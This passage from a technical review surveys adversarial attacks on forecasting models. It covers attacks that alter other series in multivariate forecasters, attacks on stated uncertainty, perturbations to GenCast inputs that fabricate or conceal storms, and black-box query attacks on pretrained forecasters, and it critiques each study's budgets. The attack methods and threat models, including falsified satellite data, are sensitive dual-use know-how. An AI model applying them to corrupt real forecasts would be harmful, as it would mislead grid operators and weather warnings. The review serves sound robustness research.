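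In the examples of lowered forecasts, the attacked forecast follows the original for the first few hours and then drops well below it. The attack's objective includes only the eighteenth hour, so changing the earlier hours does nothing to advance it. An operator who checks the morning's forecast against actual demand would get little warning about the evening.

### Misleading one series through others

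DeepAR forecasts each customer from that customer's own history. A multivariate forecaster reads several series together, so false data in one can change the forecast for another. Alongside two defences, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, introduced an attack that leaves the target series untouched. The attacker solves

minimise ‖E[χ(z)] − t‖² subject to |δ| ≤ η for every reading, at most κ altered series, and δ = 0 on the target series,

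where z is the future and η is now the size limit. A check on the target customer's meter would find nothing wrong.

Finding the exact best set of κ series to alter would require searching through combinations. Their deterministic attack instead runs PGD on all the series, adds up the absolute changes to each, keeps the changes to the κ series with the largest totals and undoes the rest. PGD also alters the target series, and the attack discards that change at the end. The remaining changes were therefore chosen to work together with changes that the attack has removed. Their second, probabilistic attack avoids this by learning how likely it should be to alter each series, and by how much, and then drawing a perturbation at random. It meets the limit κ only on average, so a particular draw may alter more than κ series, or none.

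Liu and colleagues tested both on DeepVAR, a multivariate version of DeepAR, with ten series at a time. For electricity, the model used 96 hours of data to forecast the next 24, and the attacker tried to halve or double one customer's forecast for the final hour. The table gives the weighted quantile loss under the deterministic attack. This loss is twice the quantile loss averaged over levels from 10% to 90%, divided by the true values.

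| Data | No attack | 1 series altered | 3 series | 5 series | All other series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.285 | 0.341 | 0.456 | 0.577 | 0.828 |
| San Francisco traffic | 0.228 | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.277 | 0.464 |
| New York taxi rides | 1.214 | 1.315 | 1.639 | 2.032 | 2.561 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.165 | 0.243 | 0.277 | 0.426 | 0.628 |

Altering the data of one other electricity customer raised the loss by 20%, and altering five customers' data doubled it. The probabilistic attack raised the loss more, by 50% with one series and to more than triple with five. On the traffic data, however, the deterministic attack slightly improved the forecast when it altered one or three series. The taxi results mean little, because a forecast of zero at every level would score 1 on this measure, better than the model's score without an attack.

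The 20% figure is also uncertain, because it is a difference of 0.056 between two averages that Liu and colleagues report with margins of 0.17 and 0.21. They set η to half the largest value in the input, although they describe the changes as imperceptible. If the highest reading is 100 kWh, a night-time reading of 10 kWh could become 60 kWh. Their tables don't include random changes of the same size, so the results can't show how much of the damage is due to the attacker's choices.

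One comparison suggests that the choice of perturbation matters. A perturbation of series 5, computed to worsen a single-series DeepAR model's forecast of that series, raised the loss for series 1 from 0.288 to 0.322 when applied to DeepVAR's input. A perturbation of series 5 computed to worsen DeepVAR's own forecast of series 1 raised the loss to 0.390, three times the increase.

The indirect attack can also work on models that output single values. Informer, a transformer of this kind, was equally vulnerable on the traffic data. Altering one other series barely changed its mean squared error, altering three nearly doubled it, and altering all of them multiplied it by 24.

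### The mean and the spread

All of these attacks try to move the forecast's expected value. An attacker could instead change only the forecast's stated uncertainty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls an attack that lowers the stated uncertainty an overconfidence attack and one that raises it an underconfidence attack. Underconfidence attacks can lead people to disregard a model whose predictions are still good.

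Overconfident forecasts harm decisions that depend on the upper or lower part of the distribution. *Moirai 2.0* (2025), which describes a pretrained forecaster, gives the example of using the 90% quantile for capacity planning. Suppose demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6, and a supplier buys power up to the 90% quantile, which is 67.7. An attack that leaves the forecast mean at 60 but cuts the forecast standard deviation to 1.5 lowers that quantile to 61.9. If the supplier buys only that much, the risk of a shortage rises from 10% to 37%, and the average shortfall rises from 0.28 to 1.55 units.

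The attack has nearly quadrupled the risk of a shortage, but the usual error measures change much less. The error of the mean forecast stays the same, and the expected CRPS, which scores the whole distribution, rises 21%, from 3.39 to 4.09. A table of attack results that reports only these measures could therefore make the attack look mild.

The method of Dang-Nhu and colleagues could be used for such an attack. The variance of a forecast is E[y²] − (E[y])², so the attacker can estimate the gradients of both expectations in the same way and add a penalty for moving the mean. They didn't test this. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, came closer by defining robustness in terms of the whole distribution. They measured change by the Wasserstein distance, which for a single future hour is the average gap between the old and new quantiles. In the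 example above, the distance is 3.6, although the mean has not moved. But they used this distance only in their definition and theory. In their experiments, they repeated the attack of Dang-Nhu and colleagues on DeepAR with four data sets and measured the error of the point forecast.

Direct evidence on attacking the spread of a predicted distribution comes from outside forecasting. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked models that average over many plausible settings of their weights. One of their attacks steers an expectation, as above. The other steers the whole predictive distribution towards a chosen one by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The gradient of this divergence contains a ratio of two averages. Estimating each average from samples and dividing gives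 a biased result, so they correct the bias by combining estimates from different numbers of samples.

The second attack was tested on a small neural network that rates wine from 11 chemical measurements, with the goal of doubling the mean rating and quadrupling the variance. For one wine, the predicted probability of a score above 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9. In a separate test on a classifier of handwritten digits, raising the model's uncertainty about digits was easier than lowering its uncertainty about images of letters, which were not in its training data.

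It is unclear whether overconfidence attacks would also be the harder kind against forecasters. In the linear regression models that Arce and colleagues used to build intuition, the noise level is the same for every input, so only the uncertainty due to limited training data can change, and it grows as an input moves away from that data. DeepAR, however, computes σ from the input window, so an attacker can influence σ directly. Altering a few readings to make a volatile customer look steady might be enough to narrow the forecast.

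Intervals that do not depend on the model's own σ are harder for an attacker to narrow. Split conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the model's errors on held-out data. In its simplest form, every interval has the same width, and tampering with the input can only move the centre. This may still leave the outcome outside the interval, because the coverage guarantee depends on new data resembling the held-out data. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that also attacking the held-out data can keep coverage near its intended level over a range of attack strengths. They did not study time series specifically.

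### Newer forecasters

Some recent designs let an attacker avoid differentiating through random samples, the difficulty that Dang-Nhu and colleagues had to solve. The first version of Moirai typically drew 100 samples per step from a mixture of distributions, which reparametrisation handles badly. *Moirai 2.0* replaced this with quantiles that the network outputs directly, so an attacker with the weights can differentiate the 90% level without sampling noise. Diffusion forecasters make the problem harder because their samples pass through many denoising steps. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) found that an attack on one such model lost strength without a good approximation of that process.

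Recent attack studies still concentrate on the central forecast. Zhang and colleagues include two probabilistic models, Chronos and Moirai, among their six pretrained forecasters and use CRPS as one of their measures, but their attacks aim to alter the predicted trajectory. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues use the width of the prediction interval to decide when to attack but do not try to change it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* maximises squared error and leaves targeted attacks to future work. None of the three studies tests an attack that narrows the forecast distribution without changing its mean.

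Such a test would need a baseline, because the stated spread is often wrong without any attack. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared stated probabilities with how often outcomes fell below the predicted levels. On one of its measures, averaged over 42 test configurations, the calibration error was 0.046 for Moirai-Base and 0.099 for the small version of Chronos-T5. Drawing 500 samples instead of 20 lowered these errors by less than a tenth, so most of the error comes from the distributions themselves. Across the models tested, the error at the worst forecast step more than doubled from short horizons to long ones. An operator therefore can't treat too many outcomes outside the predicted range as a sign of tampering, especially at long horizons.

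## Attacks on generative weather models

Diffusion forecasters have had their greatest success in weather prediction. Google DeepMind's GenCast, introduced in a 2023 paper of the same name by Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, beat the leading physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 measures and produces a 15-day global forecast in 8 minutes. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Erik Imgrund, Thorsten Eisenhofer and Konrad Rieck made small changes to GenCast's input that caused it to forecast storms and heat waves that were not coming and miss some that were. The atmosphere is chaotic and also turns small disturbances into large ones, so the attack may exploit either a defect of the model or a sensitivity that any accurate model must have.

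### How GenCast produces a forecast

GenCast describes the atmosphere by the values of more than 80 variables, such as temperature and wind at various heights, at every point of a global grid. Imgrund and colleagues used a version with a one-degree grid, which has 65,160 points and more than five million values per state. The model takes two states, 12 hours apart, and predicts the state 12 hours after the later one. What it generates is a rescaled change, Z, from the latest state:

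X(t+1) = X(t) + S·Z

Here S converts Z back into physical units. Z starts as random noise. At each denoising step, the network takes the current Z, the two past states and the noise level, and estimates what Z would be without noise. The procedure then moves Z towards that estimate and lowers the noise level. Imgrund and colleagues count 40 such steps. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) reports 20 for the same model, probably because most steps call the network twice.

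The finished state then becomes the newest input, and the older of the two past states is dropped. A 15-day forecast repeats this 30 times, which takes about 1,200 passes through the network. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which compares GenCast with a newer model, describes how independent runs from the same two states form an ensemble.

### From observations to the grid

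The input states are themselves estimates. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites do not take their readings at grid points, so forecasting centres combine the readings into a complete grid. This procedure, data assimilation, weighs the observations against the background, a short forecast that starts from the previous grid. For a single temperature x with background b and observation y, it minimises

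(x − b)²/σ_b² + (x − y)²/σ_o²

where σ_b and σ_o are the typical errors of the background and the observation. If the background is 20 °C with an error of 1 °C and a thermometer reads 22 °C with an error of 2 °C, the best estimate is 20.4 °C.

Raising the thermometer's reading by 1 °C would raise the estimate by only 0.2 °C. If 20 equally good instruments observed the same spot, falsifying one reading by 1 °C would shift the estimate by 0.04 °C. But the next background is a short forecast that starts from the estimate, so repeated shifts can accumulate. With one thermometer, five rounds of the same falsification would shift the estimate by 0.67 °C, assuming the forecast preserves the shift each time.

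Satellites supply nearly 90% of the observational data. About a hundred contribute, run by operators in many countries, and a satellite in polar orbit passes over every grid point roughly twice a day. Imgrund and colleagues therefore consider an attacker who controls one such satellite, perhaps the state that operates it. Their experiments used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made by data assimilation. GenCast was also trained on ERA5.

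### Differentiating through the denoising

An attacker who has the model's weights needs the gradient of the forecast with respect to the two input states. A two-day GenCast forecast takes four rounds of 40 denoising steps, or 160 passes through the network. Computing the exact gradient would require keeping the intermediate results of all 160 passes, which is impractical. GenCast's training avoids this difficulty by treating each denoising step separately: the network predicts the finished state directly from a randomly chosen noise level. Two earlier attacks on diffusion models, AdvDM and DP-Attacker, used this shortcut.

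The shortcut makes the search erratic. A change to the input can alter the result only slightly at a low noise level but a great deal at a high one. The effect also depends on the random noise the run started from.

Imgrund and colleagues instead divide the range of noise levels into n parts and draw one level from each. They start with noise at the highest level, denoise to the next, and continue down to zero. They used n = 2, so a two-day forecast took 8 passes instead of 160. They drew new noise levels and new noise for each of the 50 gradient steps, which favours perturbations that work across random draws. They also averaged the gradient over successive steps and gradually shrank the step size.

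After each step, a projection brings the changes to each variable back within the budget:

Π(δ) = (δ − μ) · min(ε, s)/s

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the changes to that variable across the whole grid. Suppose the grid has three points, ε is 0.07, and the attack raises the value at the first point by 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged. Subtracting the mean gives 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, whose standard deviation is 0.14. Halving these values brings the standard deviation down to the limit of 0.07 and leaves changes of about 0.10, −0.05 and −0.05. Because the changes must average zero, the attacker cannot warm the whole planet and can warm some places only by cooling others.

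### What the 0.25% budget measures

According to the paper's abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. In the experiments, however, the attack could change all five million values in each state. The experiments capped the added noise at 0.25% relative to the background error, which Imgrund and colleagues estimated by comparing GenCast's own 12-hour forecasts with the ERA5 states for the same times.

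This still leaves two possible meanings. The perturbation's standard deviation could be 0.25% of the background error. Or the perturbation could increase the total noise by 0.25%, which allows a much larger change, because independent errors add as squares. Raising a standard deviation from 1 to 1.0025 takes added noise with a standard deviation of

√(1.0025² − 1) = 0.071

or 7% of the background error. The second meaning is very likely the right one. Ueyama and colleagues reran the attack with a budget of 0.07 in normalised units, which they took from the original code. If GenCast's 12-hour temperature forecasts were typically wrong by 1 °C, the attacker could thus add changes with a standard deviation of 0.07 °C.

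The limit applies to the grid as a whole, so individual points can change by more. An attack confined to 1% of the grid could change each of those points by ten times as much, or 0.7 °C in this example, and one confined to 65 points could change each by more than 2 °C. The attack does not seem to concentrate its changes this strongly, since Ueyama and colleagues found that its changes were spread more widely over the grid than those of their own method. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that even a statistical test given a perfect description of the natural noise would detect only about 3% of successful wind and temperature attacks.

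The attack corresponds only loosely to control of a single satellite. Imgrund and colleagues reason that one satellite in a hundred accounts, on average, for more than 1% of the total observation error, and they chose the lower figure of 0.25% to be cautious. But a satellite's share of the error does not determine which patterns its operator could create. Assimilation spreads each observation over neighbouring points and related variables, so the operator could not set five million values individually.

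### Fabricated extremes

The main experiment used 100 places drawn at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, each with a random date in 2022. For each place, the attack altered the two input states two days ahead, with the aim of raising the wind speed, temperature or rainfall. The reported change is the median over a five-member ensemble.

| | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain in 12 hours |
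|---|---|---|---|
| Increase at the largest budget | 30.7 m/s | 24.6 °C | 221 mm |
| Added noise needed for an "extreme" | about 0.08% | about 0.08% | under 0.05% |
| Effect left with simpler optimisation | 89% | 93% | 54% |
| Effect left with a single noise level | 59% | 72% | 34% |
| Effect left with both simplifications | 56% | 63% | 18% |

An increase of 30.7 m/s is 111 km/h, close to hurricane force. Imgrund and colleagues defined an extreme by taking the largest departure from normal in each year at each grid point, finding the 99th percentile, and averaging it over the globe. For rain, the threshold is 67 mm above normal in 12 hours, according to the figure Ueyama and colleagues use. A global average is a crude standard because such a downpour is far more unusual in Cairo than in Manila.

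The bottom three rows come from a smaller test on 200 of the 1,500 combinations of place, variable and budget. Using two noise levels mattered more than refining the optimisation. Even the crudest version of the attack kept more than half of the full attack's effect on wind and temperature, so the model's weakness there does not depend on a sophisticated approximation. But a simpler attack would have made GenCast's rain forecasts look much safer than they are. AdvDM and DP-Attacker never reached the thresholds for wind and rain within the budget.

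Attacks on places farther from the equator needed somewhat more noise. Imgrund and colleagues suspect this is because the grid points are closer together towards the poles. The global thresholds may also contribute, at least for rain, since heavy rain is easier to produce where the air is warm and moist.

The experiment did not include random changes of the same size as a control, so it doesn't directly measure how much of the effect comes from the choice of perturbation. However, GenCast's random draws cannot explain a median increase of 24.6 °C, and all weather models routinely receive inputs with small random errors.

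An attacker would not need to approximate the denoising for some newer ensemble models. ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, for instance, create their ensembles by injecting random noise into the network. An attacker could hold that noise fixed and differentiate the forecast directly, as the reparametrised attack on DeepAR does. The GenCast experiments cannot establish whether these models are as sensitive as GenCast.

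### Concealed storms and heat

The attacker hides a real event by lowering the forecast over a whole region. Imgrund and colleagues tried this on three historical events, each time altering the input two and a half days before the peak and using the full budget.

Cyclone Amphan struck India and Bangladesh in May 2020. GenCast correctly forecast heavy rain over the region from the original data, but with the altered data it forecast that the storm would drop its rain over the sea and weaken before landfall. The forecast's intermediate states looked like a plausible decay of the storm, so a forecaster would have seen nothing odd in them.

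The attack on the European heat wave of 2006 was cruder. It targeted only the eastern part of the hot area, but the heat also disappeared from neighbouring regions, and the new forecast had temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which any meteorologist would question during a summer heat wave. The forecast was this cold because the attack's objective was the lowest possible temperature. An attacker could instead aim for the temperature of an ordinary summer's day.

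For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack lowered the forecast wind at the true landfall site near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast. The forecast centre of low pressure shifted too, although the attack's objective did not include pressure. The three cases were hand-picked and do not give a success rate for concealment.

### What the attacker would need

Imgrund and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's weights, which is realistic for GenCast and many of its competitors because their developers have published the weights. An operational system with 12-hour steps issues only one forecast per step, so a black-box attacker would need 500 days to make even 1,000 queries, a small number for such attacks. An attacker could instead train an imitation of the model on past forecasts and attack that, but would have no control over the inputs in those records and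 would again need a long time.

A larger limitation is that the experiments change the assimilated state directly. A real attacker would control only some of the observations that go into that state, and would have to work out which false readings would produce the intended change after assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their small budget makes up for this difference, but nobody has shown that falsified satellite readings can produce the required pattern. Models that forecast directly from observations would remove this obstacle, because the attacker could compute gradients for the readings themselves.

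The experiments also cover only a single forecast. In practice, a new forecast replaces the old one every few hours, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until somebody acted on it. Repetition could help the attacker, because each altered grid shapes the next background and smaller changes could accumulate over several days, but Imgrund and colleagues did not test this.

### Attacks on deterministic weather models

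Models that give a single forecast don't sample randomly, so attackers can use ordinary gradient methods on them. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked Nvidia's original FourCastNet, which predicts 20 variables in six-hour steps. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected after 120 hours. Penalties kept the fields smooth and within a normal range, and masks confined the changes to one variable or one region.

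Arif and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, based on a misleading comparison with random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. The perturbations are smaller than the noise overall, but the noise covers all 20 variables, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in normalised units, and the attack changes only one. When the attack altered only surface temperature, its overall size was 0.565 times that of the noise, which comes to 0.565 × 0.3 × √20, or 0.76 standard deviations per value. One standard deviation of global surface temperature is about 21 °C, so this is a change of roughly 16 °C. When the attack altered only temperatures over South America, its overall size was 0.105 times that of the noise, but the changes came to about 12 °C at each point in the patch, and even so the forecast did not fully match its target there. Arif and colleagues illustrate their results with maps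 from a single starting date, so the study gives little evidence of how easily a subtle attack would succeed.

*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower attack, which tried to shift the temperature forecast for one place and its surroundings by 9 to 10 °C. The attack used a wavelet transform to split the input into smooth patterns and fine detail, and put most of the change into the detail. It could change any value by up to 2.5 standard deviations, about 53 °C, but the average change was only 0.18 °C. The best of several draws of random noise changed the input by 3.6 °C on average, and the resulting forecast still missed the target by 12 times as much as the attack's did. The model tested was a version of FourCastNet retrained to forecast temperature alone on a very coarse grid, so the result may not carry over to the full model.

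For rainfall, the best random draw came as close to the target as the wavelet attack did, but its error outside the target area was more than 80 times as large.

Cyclone tracks are harder to attack because separate software extracts them from the forecast and provides no gradients. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate that software and used it to attack Google DeepMind's GraphCast. They tried to redirect 9.5-day forecasts of ten major cyclones by altering the model's two input states. The attack succeeded for 65% of the target tracks, compared with 4% for an existing gradient attack. A forecast counted as a success if at least half of its positions lay within two degrees of the target.

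For Hurricane Zeta in 2020, Deng and colleagues' attacks could erase the storm from the forecast or shift its track by an average of 240 km, but a shift of 480 km failed. The changes to the inputs were also large. The perturbation budget was three standard deviations, and some altered inputs put the 300 hPa pressure surface, normally about 9 km up, some 770 m above the highest level in the team's cyclone data. They attribute the need for a large budget to the atmosphere's chaotic dynamics, but this explanation is odd because chaos amplifies small changes, which should make a small budget more effective.

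### Would the real atmosphere react in the same way?

If the slightly altered state of the atmosphere would really have led to a hurricane, a model that forecasts the hurricane from that state is correct, and only the input data are wrong. A physics-based model would have made the same forecast.

The size of the effect does not rule this out. Growth from 0.07 °C to 24.6 °C in two days is 350-fold, which seems far too much for real weather, but the attack chooses more than ten million values together. With that many values, the √n advantage of chosen changes over random ones in the linear example would exceed 3,000. Physics-based models also have millions of inputs, so a chosen perturbation would move their forecasts much further than ordinary measurement error does.

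The direct test would be to run a physics-based model from the same altered states, but none of these attack studies did so. Ueyama and colleagues explain that this is difficult because such a model needs a starting state in which pressure, wind and temperature are in balance, and a perturbation that ignores this balance may quickly die out. If the physics itself damped the perturbation, that would be strong evidence of a flaw in GenCast, but this damping is hard to distinguish from side effects of converting the data between the two models.

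Indirect evidence comes from studies of how errors grow in AI weather models without an attacker. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow fastest, amplified by small-scale processes such as thunderstorms, and then spread to larger scales. Each further reduction in the initial error therefore extends the useful forecast by less. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found this butterfly effect in two physics-based models, where the smallest perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In AI models trained on ERA5 or on the output of one of the physics-based models, small perturbations grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. The two kinds of model behaved alike only for larger perturbations.

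Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the difference to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design on a simplified chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The networks trained on all the data reproduced the explosive error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals. The published versions of Huawei's Pangu-Weather show the same pattern. The version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacks the butterfly effect. The version with 1-hour steps comes close to the error growth of a physics-based model but gives useful forecasts for only 2 days.

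AI weather models are thus less sensitive to tiny random errors than the atmosphere is. This weakens the chaos objection, since a sensitivity that the models lack can hardly explain their response to a tiny perturbation. It does not refute the objection, however, because the attack's perturbations are not random and it is unclear whether 7% of the background error counts as tiny or large in these experiments.

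*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread of GenCast's 50-member ensemble with that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over five days in the summer of 2021. At scales of 4,000 km and more, the spread grew at a similar rate in both. At 400 km, it was already near its maximum at the first forecast step in both, so the comparison could not show how GenCast amplifies small errors at that scale. GenCast's ensemble members also all start from the same input and differ only through the model's random noise, whereas an attack changes the input. Still, the realistic growth at large scales makes it plausible that part of the attack's effect is how real weather would respond to the same change.

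Ueyama and colleagues come closest to separating the two explanations. They want to control the weather, so they look for small changes to the atmosphere that would prevent extreme rain. They adjust GenCast's denoising instead of altering a state directly. At each step, they nudge the estimate of the clean state towards less rain, and the remaining steps pull it back towards states that are likely under GenCast. The perturbation is the difference between the result and the normal forecast. On 219 extreme rain events from 2022, they compare this method with an adapted version of the attack by Imgrund and colleagues. Both methods change only temperature and wind 12 hours before the rain.

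The attack removed 95% of the rain in the target region. In several cases the rain disappeared, whereas the guided method moved it to neighbouring areas, as one would expect if the air still held the same moisture. The attack also made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, although such rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. When the team gave the altered states to GraphCast, the attack reduced the rain in the illustrated cases from India and Brazil, but not sufficiently in the one from Japan. These results suggest that the attack relies partly on quirks of GenCast.

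The guided perturbations were smaller than the attack's but still removed up to 85% of the forecast rain, with much less disturbance elsewhere. GenCast is highly sensitive even to changes that look like weather. It is unclear whether the atmosphere is equally sensitive, because the plausibility checks depend largely on GenCast's internal representations and on GraphCast, which learned from the same kind of data and may share GenCast's errors.

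Imgrund and colleagues suggest checking forecasts of extreme weather against a physics-based model. This would expose a false alarm only if the perturbation exploits the network. If it exploits the atmosphere's own sensitivity, both models will forecast the same storm. The check would also miss attacks that conceal a storm, because only forecasts of extreme weather would be checked.

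## Pretrained forecasters and attacks that only query the model

Some companies sell forecasts from a pretrained model but keep its weights private. A TimeGPT customer, for example, uploads a series and receives a forecast. An attacker with the same access is limited to black-box attacks. Because every customer uses the same model, an attacker who knows roughly what a victim's context window contains can test attacks on their own account before altering the victim's data.

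### Finding a useful change by trial

Let g(δ) be the attacker's score for a perturbation δ, such as the distance between the altered forecast and the clean one. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient by nudging one reading at a time:

∂g/∂δᵢ ≈ (g(δ + μuᵢ) − g(δ − μuᵢ)) / 2μ

Here μ is a small number and uᵢ is a vector with a 1 at reading i and zeros elsewhere. The attacker then steps along the estimated gradient as in PGD. Each reading needs two queries, so a window of 168 hourly readings takes 336 queries per gradient, and 40 steps take 13,440.

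This slope estimate can fail when a forecaster rounds its input. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) describes how Amazon's pretrained forecaster Chronos sorts values into a fixed number of bins and treats each bin as a token, the unit of text a language model processes. If a small change leaves a reading in the same bin, the forecast doesn't change and the estimated slope is zero. If the forecaster also samples its output, dividing by a small μ magnifies the random difference between two runs.

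SimBA ("simple black-box attack") doesn't need gradients. The attacker picks a random direction, tries a step forwards and, if that fails, a step backwards, and keeps whichever improves the score. Suppose a forecast is the weighted sum of the last four readings, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. If the readings are 50, 52, 54 and 56 kWh, the forecast is 54.2 kWh, and the attacker wants it to be 50. The attacker picks the third reading and a step of 2 kWh. Raising the reading to 56 gives a forecast of 54.6, further from the target. Lowering it to 52 gives 53.8, so the attacker keeps that change. This took two queries, plus one at the start for the clean forecast. One pass over 168 readings takes between 169 and 337 queries, or about 253 if half of the forward steps succeed.

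If the forecaster is linear and the attacker wants to make one prediction as low as possible, a single pass with steps as large as the budget finds the best perturbation. This is not guaranteed for real forecasters, and smaller steps require more passes.

A direction can also be a pattern across many readings, such as a wave. In the example, lowering all four readings by 1 kWh has the same Euclidean length as lowering only the third by 2 kWh, but the first change moves the forecast by 1 and the second by only 0.4.

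Evolution strategies test random patterns u₁ to uₙ and average them, weighted by their effect on the score:

∇g ≈ (1/2nσ) · Σ [g(δ + σuₖ) − g(δ − σuₖ)] · uₖ

Here σ sets the size of the probes. With 168 readings and 20 pairs of queries, the estimate for a linear forecaster has a cosine similarity of only about 0.33 with the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match. If the forecaster responded to only 16 frequency components and the attacker drew patterns from those alone, the same 40 queries would give a similarity of about 0.74.

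*TSFAdv*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, exploits this. It measures how sensitive forecasters are to changes in the strength and timing of each frequency and uses the result to guide an evolution strategy. With 200 queries against seven architectures, it achieved median gains of 38.78% in dynamic time warping distance, which compares two curves after stretching time to line up their features, and 26.47% in a measure of mismatched slopes. Both metrics describe the shape of the forecast, so the gains are weak evidence of how much the forecasting error grew.

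### Six models, eight data sets

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of pretrained forecasters, attacking six models on eight data sets that cover road traffic, web operations, electricity, electrical transformers, sales, weather, solar power and births. The models read 128 past values. Four of them allow ordinary gradient attacks. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert their inputs into discrete categories, so Zhang and colleagues attacked those two only through queries.

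Their measure of damage is the relative error deviation:

RED = (attacked error − clean error) / clean error

A RED of 0 means the attack had no effect, and 1 means it doubled the error. Each result is an average over 16 budgets, which combine four limits on the size of each change with four limits on the share of readings changed. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the eight data sets.

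| Model | PGD, using the weights | SimBA, using queries |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Time-MoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not run | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not run | 0.52 to 2.50 |

PGD increased the error of TimesFM's forecasts by 15 to 49 times the clean error, and that of the other three models' forecasts by less than twice the clean error. On the solar data, TimesFM's clean error was 36% of actual output, so a RED of 48.79 implies an average error of roughly 18 times actual output, a forecast any operator would reject. On the births data, its clean error was 2%, so a RED of 30 implies an error of around 60%.

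PGD's effect on TimesFM was 10 to 29 times as large as SimBA's, depending on the data set. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have protected the model considerably against these particular attacks, but TimesFM's weights are public.

ZOO was the least effective attack, largely because Zhang and colleagues allowed it only 500 queries. Estimating one full gradient takes two queries for each of the 128 readings, or 256 in total, so ZOO could complete one estimate and most of a second, while PGD took 300 steps. The ranking shows that ZOO needs many queries, but not how much damage it could do with more of them.

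### Were the changes small?

Zhang and colleagues describe the perturbations as minimal. They limit each change to ε times the variance of the window, with ε from 0.25 to 1. If demand follows a smooth daily cycle between 40 and 60 kWh, its variance is 50, so the formula as printed would let the attacker change each reading by up to 50 kWh at ε = 1. It is more plausible that the experiments first rescaled each series to a variance of 1, in which case the limit would be one standard deviation, or 7.1 kWh.

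Even a limit of 7.1 kWh is large, because an attacker who can change every reading by that much can shrink the daily swing from 20 kWh to about 6. A good forecaster should then predict a much flatter day, because its input is much flatter. At ε = 0.25 the limit is 1.8 kWh, or 3.5% of average demand, which could pass for ordinary variation. The table's averages combine the large and small limits, so they don't show how much damage the subtle attacks did. Some of the study's illustrations of attacked forecasts used ε as high as 5.

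The damage is also hard to interpret because the original version of the study compares attacks with each other but not with random changes of the same size, and because it ignores the overlap between windows, which Su and colleagues account for. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, account for both the overlap and the fact that a live attacker cannot change past readings. A SimBA attacker could still run all the trials on a private account, but would have to guess readings that had not yet arrived.

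### Hidden gradients

On all eight data sets, SimBA damaged Time-MoE's forecasts more than PGD did. On the weather data, the RED was 0.41 for SimBA and 0.04 for PGD. An attacker who has the weights can also run SimBA, so the PGD figure is not a fair measure of the model's resistance to a white-box attack.

Time-MoE is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks. A small change to a reading can make the router abruptly switch subnetworks, but the gradient doesn't capture the effect of switching. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this disrupts PGD. That is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by replacing the abrupt switch with a gradual one when computing gradients. PGD's fixed step size could also be at fault. The tested version of Moirai has no such router, yet SimBA slightly outdid PGD on its web operations forecasts too,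 with a RED of 0.39 against 0.35.

Rounding in Chronos and TabPFN-TS makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, but an attacker who has the weights could ignore the rounding when computing gradients and apply it only when testing the result. The SimBA figures for these two models are therefore a lower limit on the damage such an attacker could do.

There is stronger evidence that UniTS is robust. Neither attack more than doubled its error on seven of the eight data sets, and SimBA barely affected it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training on several tasks at once, but the comparison includes only one model of this kind, so its other design features could equally explain the result.

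### Steering the forecast

The targets that Zhang and colleagues set for the forecasts all follow one formula, where x̂ is the clean forecast:

y(τ) = a · x̂(τ) + c(τ)

Scaling used a = 0.5 or 2, and flipping used a = −1. For a drift, c grows with the step τ, and for a local offset, c is nonzero over only part of the horizon. The score is now the share of the distance to the target that the attack covered, so 1 means the forecast reached the target and a negative score means it ended up further from the target.

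When the target was a scaled, flipped or drifting forecast, PGD covered 58% to 80% of the distance to the target for TimesFM and 32% to 64% for Moirai. SimBA covered 42% to 63% for TimesFM and 37% to 69% for TabPFN-TS, but at most 6% for Chronos. Time-MoE again looked safe only under PGD, which covered at most 23% of the distance and sometimes moved the forecast away from the target. SimBA covered 38% to 60% for the same model.

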